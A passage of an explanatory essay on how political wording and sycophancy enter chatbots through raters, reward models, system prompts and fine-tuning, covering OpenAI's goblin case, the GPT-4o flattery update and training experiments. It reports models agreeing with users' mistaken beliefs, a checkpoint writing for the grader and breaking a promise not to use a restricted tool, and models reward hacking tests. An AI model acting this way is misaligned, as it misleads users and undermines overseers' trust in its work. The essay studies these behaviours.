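The bonus b reflects the raters' general taste and applies to every user. The bonus c produces sycophancy and is zero when the user has given no sign of their politics.

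Both bonuses come from raters, however, because the user in a training example doesn't usually score the answer. A model learns to agree with users if raters reward agreement in other people's conversations. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may find agreement kinder or more supportive without sharing the belief, or may share the belief and reward the answer as correct. They conjecture that shared belief matters most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

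The remedies also differ. Hiring raters with varied politics could cancel a general taste for one side's phrases. It would do less against sycophancy, because a rater of any party can reward agreement out of politeness. Including equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users in the training data would not be enough either, since the model could learn to agree with each of them. The problem extends to plain facts. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a quiz-type question, the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts.

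### An instruction in the system prompt

A system prompt can change a model's wording without further training, because the model computes the probability of an answer from all the text it is given, including the operator's instructions. The political wording therefore appears when the instruction is added and stops when it is removed, as happened with Grok's replies about South Africa.

An operator's instruction can produce political wording without mentioning politics. An operator who asks for "the voice of a caring neighbourhood energy adviser" may get whatever vocabulary such advisers use in the pretraining text. Hausfather explains Grok's antisemitic posts in a similar way. In such cases the prompt triggers wording learned in pretraining, so a published prompt can look harmless and still be part of the cause.

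If a developer runs reward training while the instruction is in place, the model may keep using political wording after the instruction is removed, for the reasons already given for bonuses in one setting.

### Hagendorff's argument that alignment leads to the left

None of these mechanisms determines which way the politics lean. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the usual aims of training do. Developers want models that are helpful, harmless and honest. He relies mainly on the last two aims, holding that a harmless and honest model must lean left.

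He writes that harmlessness in practice means rules against hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which rest on liberal ideas of harm and fairness. Developers' guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. Honesty requires a model to follow the best available evidence, and people on the far right more often deny climate change or the value of vaccines. He adds that the lean enters mainly during post-training and is not simply absorbed from web text. In his view, anyone who treats it as a defect is therefore arguing against alignment itself, the effort to make models behave according to such aims.

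He also cites research that links left-wing governments to lower inequality and better public health, and left-leaning people to more reflective thinking. Even if these findings are right, they don't show what raters reward or what models learn from the ratings.

The claim about post-training is at best half right. Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 and its pretraining data already leaned in the same direction as the later versions. But the fine-tuning data contained significantly stronger stances on five of eight policy issues, so post-training could have amplified an existing lean. These findings are correlational. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites studies in which base models instead begin near the political centre and move left with instruction tuning. The dispute is hard to settle because base models answer questionnaires erratically.

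The honesty premise has better support, which Hagendorff cites. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, after removing the few political examples they found. These models scored left-leaning political statements higher in 11 of 12 cases. The pattern by topic poorly fits Hagendorff's explanation that liberal positions agree with the scientific consensus on matters such as climate. The truth-trained models showed no significant extra lean on climate change, showed the largest on labour unions, and tilted right on taxation and the death penalty. There is no scientific consensus on whether unions are a good thing. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open.

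Training a model to be harmless requires someone to decide which harms count. A conservative might start with crime or family breakdown, and a libertarian with state coercion. Hagendorff acknowledges that a right-wing alignment built on other values is imaginable, but replies that current guidelines don't consider those values. However, developers chose the values in those guidelines and could choose others. He also says that harmlessness reflects a human-rights consensus to which liberal democracies aspire, but values shared by parties of the left and right aren't distinctively left-wing. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, likewise treats the values in the German constitution as nonpartisan and tests models against them separately from any party's positions.

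The lean also varies more than "inevitability" suggests. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* finds that models side with the left on abstract principles and with the centre-right on specific Swiss referendum bills, perhaps because they reject more proposals once the costs are explicit. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that earlier studies may have produced the lean by forcing models to choose between fixed answers. According to Harrison (2025), the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors got many models to take a more neutral stance with a small change to the prompt. Hagendorff himself allows that neutrality "might be approximated" and calls much of the research on political bias methodologically poor.

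A weaker version of his argument holds up. Under the definitions of harm that developers now use, some tilt is likely on some topics, and a chatbot shouldn't give vaccine denial half of its answer for balance. But this explains little about technical answers. A chatbot needs to give the right number of watt-hours to be honest and the carbon monoxide warning to be harmless, but it can be both without mentioning "energy justice". The argument also can't explain right-wing insertions or a government's slogans, and the studies behind it mostly record opinions. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) points out that they show which positions models appear to endorse, but not whether ideology distorts the models' reasoning about checkable facts.

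### What each explanation predicts

Each prediction in the table is for a single cause acting alone. "Sudden onset" means that the wording appears overnight although the developer has not released a new model version. To check the last column, an evaluator deletes the suspected instruction and asks the same question in a new conversation. Outsiders can run most of these tests, but they can query the base model only if the developer has released it.

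| Explanation | Present in the base model? | Depends on the user's cues? | Sudden onset? | Clusters in one product setting? | Survives removal of the instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associations from pretraining | Yes, at a similar rate | No; follows the subject of the question | No | No | Yes |
| Imitation of example answers | Rarely; common after fine-tuning | No | No; arrives with a new version | Only if the examples came from that setting | Yes |
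| Reward for a phrase | Yes, but less often | No; similar for all users | No; grows during training or across versions | Only if the bonus applied there, and it may spread | Yes |
| Adaptation to the user's presumed views | Perhaps weakly | Yes; changes with the politics the user shows | Only if the product starts supplying cues, for example from memory | Yes, where the product supplies cues about the user | Yes, as long as the cue remains |
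| Instruction in the system prompt | No | Only if the instruction refers to the user | Yes | Yes, wherever the operator uses that prompt | No, unless training has also taught the habit |

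## What has been found in rewards and preference data

Outsiders can test most of these predictions by questioning a chatbot, though they usually can't see the rewards and ratings that shaped it. But OpenAI has twice publicly explained how a reward went wrong, and academic researchers have examined reward models and preference datasets that anyone can download. None of this work measures political wording in technical answers. One of OpenAI's cases affected a coding tool but didn't involve politics, and the academic studies mostly cover political statements or questions with no single right answer.

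### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming, and a rare word can almost triple in frequency without most users ever seeing it.

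Mentions of goblins and other creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful mentor and "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the model had merely picked up a fashion from the internet.

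A prompt that asks for playful language might be enough to produce goblins, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers with those words. That figure doesn't show how much higher the reward was. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the words, because answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Deleting the words from an answer and scoring it again would be a cleaner check.

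None of this explained why goblins also appeared in answers to users without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the words through training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. In an invented example, a rise from 3.9% to 7.8% of answers with the prompt would go with a rise from 0.05% to 0.1% without it. The word's log-probability would then have grown by the same amount in both settings, as though the prompt made almost no difference to what the model learned. Shared parameters could produce that pattern. So could a second reward that favoured creatures everywhere, though this is less likely because the Nerdy reward stood out from the others in the audit. OpenAI reports no training run without the Nerdy reward, and claims only that the evidence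 "suggests" transfer.

The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because OpenAI uses some model-written answers as training examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, but most uses of "frog" were justified.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions, and provided a command for users who wanted them back.

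Comparing the two models helps to separate a prompt's effect from a trained habit. GPT-5.4's count fell when the personality was removed, which suggests that the prompt was the cause. GPT-5.5 had no such prompt, so its habit most likely came from training, and the instruction in Codex suppresses the habit without removing it.

### From goblins to politics

This sequence doesn't depend on what the word means, so "energy justice" could spread from a community adviser personality in the same way. A habit of style can evidently also get into a tool for programmers, since OpenAI's employees noticed the creatures immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex.

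So far, only an analogy with the goblin case suggests that any political phrase has spread this way, and the analogy is imperfect. Developers already train their models to be objective on political subjects, and this training might penalise a slogan, whereas OpenAI had no particular reason to train against goblins before its investigation. Also, OpenAI had designed the reward for a single personality, so the case doesn't show that ordinary raters like creature words, let alone political ones.

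Political wording would also be harder to find. The word "goblin" is irrelevant to most answers, so a simple word count exposes it. "Equity" may refer to social justice, a share of a house or a class of investment, and anyone counting it would have to separate these meanings, as OpenAI had to do with "frog". A developer's staff might well disagree about whether to remove a phrase such as "energy justice", and some might not notice it at all, whereas nobody needed persuading that the goblins were a mistake.

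### Reward models and political statements

The goblin audit dealt with a reward built for one narrow purpose. Fulay and colleagues looked for political preferences in general-purpose reward models, in a 2024 study whose models are now old. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, and told it to keep the two similar in style and length. They then scored the statements with three open reward models that other groups had trained on standard human preference data. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Larger models leaned further left, but the models also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

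The size and direction of the lean varied by topic. The three models favoured left-leaning statements by a baseline of 0.516 points of reward. They leaned a further 0.855 points left on climate change, 0.566 on infrastructure and 0.344 on renewable energy. On taxation they shifted 0.641 points to the right, which put right-leaning statements slightly ahead. Infrastructure and renewable energy are the topics closest to technical questions, but the statements were still about policy. A reward model that prefers a statement supporting public investment in clean energy might or might not prefer a battery calculation that includes a political slogan.

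More surprisingly, the same study's truth-trained reward models leaned left in 11 of 12 cases. The 12 cases combined four datasets with three sizes of the Pythia model. One dataset held science questions, another held claims about people and things drawn from Wikipedia, and a third held questions that tend to elicit falsehoods. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the fourth, a set of 4,000 obvious, uncontroversial truths and falsehoods. Political material made up only about 2% of the third dataset and less than 1% of the others, even before the researchers removed it.

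The researchers also tested whether wording could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a reward model might score right-leaning statements lower because of those words. So the researchers trained a much simpler model that uses only runs of up to three words. On the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, this model leaned the same way as the large ones, so wording is the most likely explanation there. Its lean did not match theirs on the other three datasets. Without the three doubtful cases, nine remain, and at least eight of them lean left.

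This check covers the training data but not the political statements, some of which are poorly matched. One pair sets the left-leaning claim that investment in clean energy will create jobs and a more sustainable future against the right-leaning claim that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. A reward model that scores cheerful sentences higher would choose the first even if it had no political preference. Other pairs are better matched, such as one that contrasts regulation to protect consumers with deregulation to promote innovation. Scoring the pairs again after matching them for tone would show how much cheerfulness affects the results.

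The researchers checked whether the statements represented their intended sides. A small language model gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones only 0.65 of being conservative. Some of the right-leaning statements make a conservative point in liberal vocabulary. This probably didn't create the lean, because making the two sides more alike should shrink the gap between them.

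### Models before and after tuning

If reward models lean politically, models trained with them should lean more than the base models they started from. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) compared tuned and base versions of three open models during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Each version had to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump 100 times. The tuned versions of Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5 chose Biden every time. The base version of Qwen did too, but the base version of Llama 3 chose him 85 times and that of Mixtral 47 times.

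A forced vote is a crude measure, so the researchers also asked open questions about the candidates' policies on 45 topics. Some questions were neutral, and others asked for the policies' positive or negative effects. The researchers replaced the candidates' names with letters, then scored the tone of each answer with a program that looks words up in a dictionary of positive and negative terms. The table shows how much more favourable the average tone was for Biden than for Trump.

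| Question about a candidate's policies | Gap in base models | Gap in tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.127 | 0.184 |
| Positive effects | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| Negative effects | 0.012 | 0.117 |

The gap is larger after tuning in every row, though part of the increase may come from base models being bad at answering questions. If a base model's answers drift off topic, those about the two candidates will resemble each other, and the gap will be small whatever the model's lean. The votes have a similar weakness, since all 15 of the Llama base model's votes for Trump came when the prompt listed him first, which looks more like an effect of word order than of politics. Tuning could therefore have made a faint existing lean more consistent without adding a new one. This would fit OLMo 3, whose base version already leaned the same way as its later versions.

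Potter and colleagues conclude that post-training increased the lean, but leave open which part of it did so. Their tuned models had been trained both to imitate example answers and on preference data, and comparing the first and last stages can't separate the effects of the two. The tuned models also leaned in ways that a search for political vocabulary would miss. The 18 models the researchers tested refused 35.6% of requests for the negative effects of Biden's policies and 16.9% of the same requests about Trump's. This resembles slanted selection, but all these questions were openly political.

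### Whether the preference comes from raters or from pretraining

Developers build a reward model by training a pretrained language model to predict raters' choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that some of the language model's preferences remain after this training, so raters are not the only source of a reward model's preferences.

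Researchers examined ten leading open reward models that other developers had built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every possible one-word answer. Earlier work by the same group had found that a Llama-based reward model scored versions of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one scored versions of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The difference held across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively higher, while Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with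 certain words.

The difference was one of degree. Even the Llama-based models had, on average, more relationship words than achievement words among their ten highest-scoring replies.

The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, in both the pretrained and tuned versions. They then trained their own reward models, changing only the starting model. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the beginning, narrowed for about a third of the training and then stopped narrowing. With more preference data, about 100,000 comparisons, this gap mostly disappeared, but a version that started from a third model, Qwen, still differed from the other two.

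A reward model could therefore score answers higher for using "energy justice" even if no rater had shown a preference for the phrase. Pretraining would then contribute in two ways, by making the phrase available to the chatbot and by biasing the reward model towards it. Hiring raters with varied politics would not fully solve that problem.

These results are weak evidence of left-right political leanings. Achievement and relationships aren't tied to either party. Using a dictionary of moral terms, Christian and colleagues also found that the Llama group ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma group ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Both lists mix values that people associate with the left and the right. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, each group kept its preference even when the question was about the worst thing, so those scores may reflect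 little more than a preference for the words themselves.

Still, inheritance could plausibly explain the lean in the truth-trained reward models, which Fulay and colleagues left unexplained. All of those models started from Pythia. The smallest training set, 4,000 generated statements, would be far too small to remove an inherited preference if doing so takes anywhere near 100,000 comparisons. The lean usually grew with model size, as did the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" in the tuned Llama and Gemma models. Training other base models on the same true and false statements would test this explanation.

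### What raters do with politics they didn't ask for

Raters' own tastes are easier to study in the preference data, before any reward model has learned from them. Researchers usually choose a feature, such as politeness, and check whether raters like it. The method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) can also find features that nobody thought of. It converts the two answers in each comparison into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and trains a small network to describe the difference with about four of 32 possible features. A language model then puts each feature into words, and a second one checks the description on new examples. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

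The researchers applied this method to seven public datasets. In one, Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability made raters 34 percentage points less likely to choose an answer. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. Hostility to the environment didn't explain the result, since 75% of the raters described themselves as being in the political centre or on the left. The same raters preferred answers that gave practical suggestions and didn't reframe the matter as an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique.

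Of the results in these studies, this one comes closest to measuring how raters treat unprompted political language. The general bonus b was negative here, which counts against the simplest explanation, that left-leaning raters reward left-leaning phrases wherever they appear.

The strength of the dislike varied with raters' politics and country. If individual tastes follow the bell curve that the statistical model assumes, the researchers' estimates of the average and spread imply that about a tenth of raters would favour the sustainability answers and only about 4% would favour reframing a question as a critique. A developer who drew raters mainly from such a minority could end up rewarding these answers.

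The size of the effect is partly due to how the dataset was made. Its creators prompted one language model to write four answers with "diverse values" to each question, so some answers pushed sustainability much harder than a chatbot normally would. A rater who rejects a paragraph about eco-friendly hotels might not object to a single adjective. With only 32 features per dataset, the method would probably miss a phrase that appears in one answer in a hundred and is preferred 55% of the time. The features also captured only 67% of the predictive advantage that an ordinary reward model has over chance, so they could have missed small habits.

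The evidence has a larger gap on technical answers. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might decide most of those comparisons. That is reasonable for studying taste, but it excludes the refrigerator question. Raters might penalize an irrelevant slogan even more heavily there, or they might find the number right in both answers and choose on tone.

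The other datasets show that raters' preferences depend on where they are recruited. In PRISM, whose raters discussed contentious subjects with chatbots, a neutral tone without partisan language raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 9 percentage points, and refusing to give an opinion lowered it by 14. On LMArena, a public website where people compare chatbots, raters most strongly disliked refusals, even when the request was harmful. Many developers mix several datasets, so they may be training on conflicting preferences.

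Raters' dislike of irrelevant politics could itself lead to slanted answers. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model might learn to mark down sustainability even in answers to questions where it matters. A chatbot trained with such a model might leave emissions out of a comparison between a battery and a generator, even if the user had asked about them. That would be slanted selection, caused by raters who were only trying to keep answers on the subject.

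The method can also guide repairs to preference data. In the LMArena data, the researchers swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 comparisons where raters had most clearly rewarded unsafe answers. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. A developer could try the same repair for political slogans if they were common enough for the method to find a feature for them.

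### Agreement with the user

Unlike the preferences described so far, sycophancy depends on who the user is. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) provides the main evidence for it from preference data. The researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset for 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on these labels predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

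Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Any single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness raised it too. The raters therefore slightly favored agreement, but they weren't choosing flattery over facts in general. A preference of about that size could add up over a long training run. GPT-4 judged both agreement and truthfulness, so any confusion between the two in its labels would affect the result.

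Since a small average bonus could hide large effects on particular questions, the researchers also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. When a user stated the misconception, the preference model used to train Claude 2 gave a persuasive answer that agreed with the user a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher in 45% of cases. Human raters also did worse as the misconceptions got harder. The raters had no internet access and weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so many of them may simply have found the wrong answer convincing.

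These are factual questions, and some of the study's tests of finished chatbots were technical. When asked which element completes the formula of sodium bicarbonate, GPT-4 correctly answered hydrogen, but when the user added a hesitant guess of nitrogen, it agreed with the guess. The example isn't political, but a model that abandons a correct chemical answer to please the user could presumably abandon a neutral adjective more easily.

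Using the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers instead used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, agreement with wrong answers and repetition of mistakes became less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues think that pretraining and fine-tuning probably contribute to it, in addition to raters' preference for agreement.

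### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that included users' approval in its training reward. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

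One of several changes in the update was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* relays the company's explanation that the update diluted its primary reward, which had kept sycophancy down. On this account, the new reward didn't need to be very strong to encourage sycophancy. For example, if we use invented figures in which the primary reward subtracts 0.3 points for empty agreement and the thumbs reward adds 0.5, a mixture of 60% primary and 40% thumbs gives such agreement (0.6 × −0.3) + (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.02 points. Training that used to discourage empty agreement then starts to encourage it.

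*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter account of the episode, reports that before the release some testers thought OpenAI's updated model seemed slightly "off", but that good results in user trials persuaded the company to go ahead. Nobody had explicitly told the testers to look for sycophancy. The user trials were poorly suited to catching it, because they measured whether users liked the replies, and the update had trained the model to produce replies that users liked.

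The thumbs reward could affect a model's political language because people who press thumbs-up in ChatGPT are usually judging answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues expect shared belief to have the most influence in that situation. A conservative might reward the line about climate bureaucrats and a progressive might reward "energy justice", and the model could learn to give each user the language their side likes. If people on one side press the buttons more often, the model could also learn to favor that side's vocabulary in general.

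OpenAI's explanation concerns flattery and emotional validation, so applying it to political language is conjecture. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said that including thumbs-up data at all is "risky" because he doesn't think anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. A developer could look for a political effect by comparing the thumbs given to the same technical answer with and without a political phrase, separately for users who have shown different politics.

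## Experiments that change a model's training

OpenAI reported no training run without the suspect goblin reward, so its account of how the habit spread remains an inference. Experimenters can avoid this problem by training copies of one model on data that differ in a single respect and asking every copy the same questions. If the copies' answers differ by more than chance, the training data caused the difference. Most test questions in these experiments ask for opinions, and the technical ones mainly involve code or mathematics. None of the experiments tests for political wording in an otherwise correct technical answer.

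### Writing for the grader

Reinforcement learning can give a model a specific habit that graders happen to reward. It can also teach the model to work out what the grader will reward and supply it, which is sycophancy towards the grader instead of the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards even ones. The model, a checkpoint saved partway through training, reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

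Most cases are less obvious, because graders and users usually like the same things. Suppose a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python code, and starts writing more of them. It may be doing so to score well with graders, or because it has inferred that users like them too. The increase may also come just from recent training on a lot of text about list comprehensions.

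To separate these explanations, the researchers set the grader against another authority. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, papers and textbook passages in which graders reward comprehensions while the other authority prefers for-loops, which do the same job. A second copy read the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader wants them − share when the grader wants loops

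Hypothetical shares of 70% and 20% would give a gap of 50 points. A model that followed the other authority (the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation) would have a negative gap. A model that only repeated what its training text described would have a gap near zero, because both copies' training text described both styles.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to checkpoints from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On three neutral features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow between the early and late checkpoints. The gap stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, not to authorities in general. The pattern was similar in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not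 to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish its task without it. The late checkpoint's beliefs about what the grader rewarded strongly affected whether it kept its promise, while the early checkpoint's beliefs had only a slight effect.

The researchers also checked the measure on models whose biases they already knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favored the authority it had been trained to flatter. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward had a grader gap of 86 points on comprehensions. The unmodified model already had a gap of 33 points, which suggests that reward-seeking isn't limited to unfinished checkpoints.

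Comprehensions and loops are both correct, so these results are direct evidence that a model's beliefs about graders can change the style of a technical answer. That style isn't political, but the results suggest that a model could also use political wording without having been rewarded for it. For example, a model might have read during pretraining that raters lean left, and add "energy justice" to please them even though no rater had rewarded the phrase. An evaluator could test this by training a model on documents in which graders like the phrase and users dislike it, and another on documents with the roles reversed. The outcome is hard to predict from the coding results, because developers train their models to avoid taking political sides and have no similar reason to discourage comprehensions.

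### From one system prompt to others

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately recreated the goblin habit. They had a language model answer varied user questions and always include the word "Goblin", then trained two small open models to imitate the answers. All the training examples for a given model carried the same system prompt, and the researchers compared how often the model mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others. They did this with 15 prompts and four habits, training 120 models in total. The other three habits were short reasoning, praise for the user's solution, and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

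How far the habit of mentioning goblins spread to other prompts depended on the training prompt. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others, a difference of 9.6 percentage points. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the difference was 61.9 points, so the habit was largely limited to that prompt.

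This seems to contradict OpenAI's experience, since the Nerdy personality was also a playful mentor and its habit of mentioning goblins spread to answers given without it. But ChatGPT mentioned goblins far more often with Nerdy than without it, so by this measure the habit was also largely confined to that personality. Even a small increase can be noticeable when it affects all of a product's other answers.

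Zhao and colleagues suggest that the differences arise because a model has a default character, the helpful assistant, which also influences its behaviour under other prompts. Training under a prompt that resembles the default would change this shared character, so the habit would spread to other prompts. To measure resemblance, they fed the model 10,000 web texts under each prompt, averaged its internal activity, and compared the result with the average when no prompt was added. The further a prompt was from the default before training, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt afterwards, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3 4B and 0.59 in Llama.

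A correlation could have other causes, so the researchers also moved some prompts closer to the default. Before teaching the model a habit, they trained it to answer under a given prompt as it would have answered without one. The habits then spread more widely in all nine combinations they tried. However, distance from the default only roughly predicts how widely a habit spreads. Training the playful mentor to answer like a "Competitor" character left it further from the default than training it to answer like an "Angel", yet the goblin habit then spread more from the Competitor version.

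If the theory holds for political phrases, a community adviser personality that barely differs from the ordinary chatbot would leak the phrase "energy justice" more readily than a theatrical personality would.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't limit how a model changes under other prompts, so Zhao and colleagues also tested adding a penalty for changes in the model's answers without the system prompt. Llama's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 64.0%. Forbidding a behavior in the prompt was much less reliable. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems under one prompt cheated in 53.6% of answers under a prompt that forbade it.

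### From one subject to others

Training a model on one subject can also change how it responds on others. Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, a result known as emergent misalignment. In a later experiment, they trained a model to give outdated bird names, and it began to respond as if it were the nineteenth century in other contexts too. One explanation is that the model infers what sort of author would write the training answers and imitates that author elsewhere. If so, a model trained on one side's views about taxes might also express that side's views about policing.

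Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, provided early evidence that training a model on slanted answers about one topic can shift its answers on others. They had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on six topics, without naming the leaning. They then trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one side on one topic, after removing questions that touched on the other topics. A classifier scored the models' new answers from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Both models usually moved in the intended direction on the other topics as well. For example, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. In some tests, 100 examples clearly shifted Llama's answers.

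These results are limited evidence about unprompted political language, because the test questions were designed to draw out political views and the prompt for collecting answers told the model to reflect "a distinct political ideology". The training may therefore have changed which side a model takes when told to take one, rather than whether it raises politics unasked. The science questions weren't technical either, since they came from opinion surveys or imitated them.

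In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same questions to look for the spread inside four newer open models. They compared left-trained and right-trained copies and found that about 4% of neurons, the network's small computing units, differed in activity between the copies on all six topics. Copying the activity of these neurons from a right-trained model into the original moved its answers rightwards on every topic, which is good evidence that these neurons affect the stance.

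Zhang and colleagues then froze these neurons during training and report that this reduced the spread to other topics by about 20%. For Llama 3.1 8B, that figure matches the average fall in their error measure in absolute terms, from about 0.63 to 0.42, which is about a third of the starting value. Freezing randomly chosen neurons made the spread slightly worse. Most of the spread remained after the identified neurons were frozen, so it must also have other causes.

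### Sports teams, economics and food safety

Training on less openly political data can also change a model's political answers. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5 32B on 98 examples in which it named a favourite team from a coastal US state, and another on 99 examples with Southern teams. On nine questions about matters such as abortion and immigration, the two copies gave similar ratings that often differed from the original model's. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the original was almost certain to answer 9. Terry had expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative.

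These ratings may not reflect political views. When Terry asked for reasons, some answers contradicted the rating and others were nonsense, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". He suggests that the copies may have lost some coherence, or may just have learned to state opinions. A third copy trained to name a favourite fruit would help show whether sports teams mattered.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used better controls. They wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose, and trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. The two partisan copies moved in opposite directions on criminal justice, history and other subjects absent from the training data. On science and technology, the right-trained copy moved 0.17 points to the right and the left-trained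 copy 0.23 to the left, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 on economics. Answers to control questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. The result held when the models had to choose between two fixed answers, a test that needs no LLM grader.

The researchers class science and technology as an ideological subject, so these results don't show how the training would affect a battery calculation. They also tested the trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the economics copies scored within one percentage point of the original. GSM8K measures only whether the final number is right, so a model could score well and still add a political slogan to every solution.

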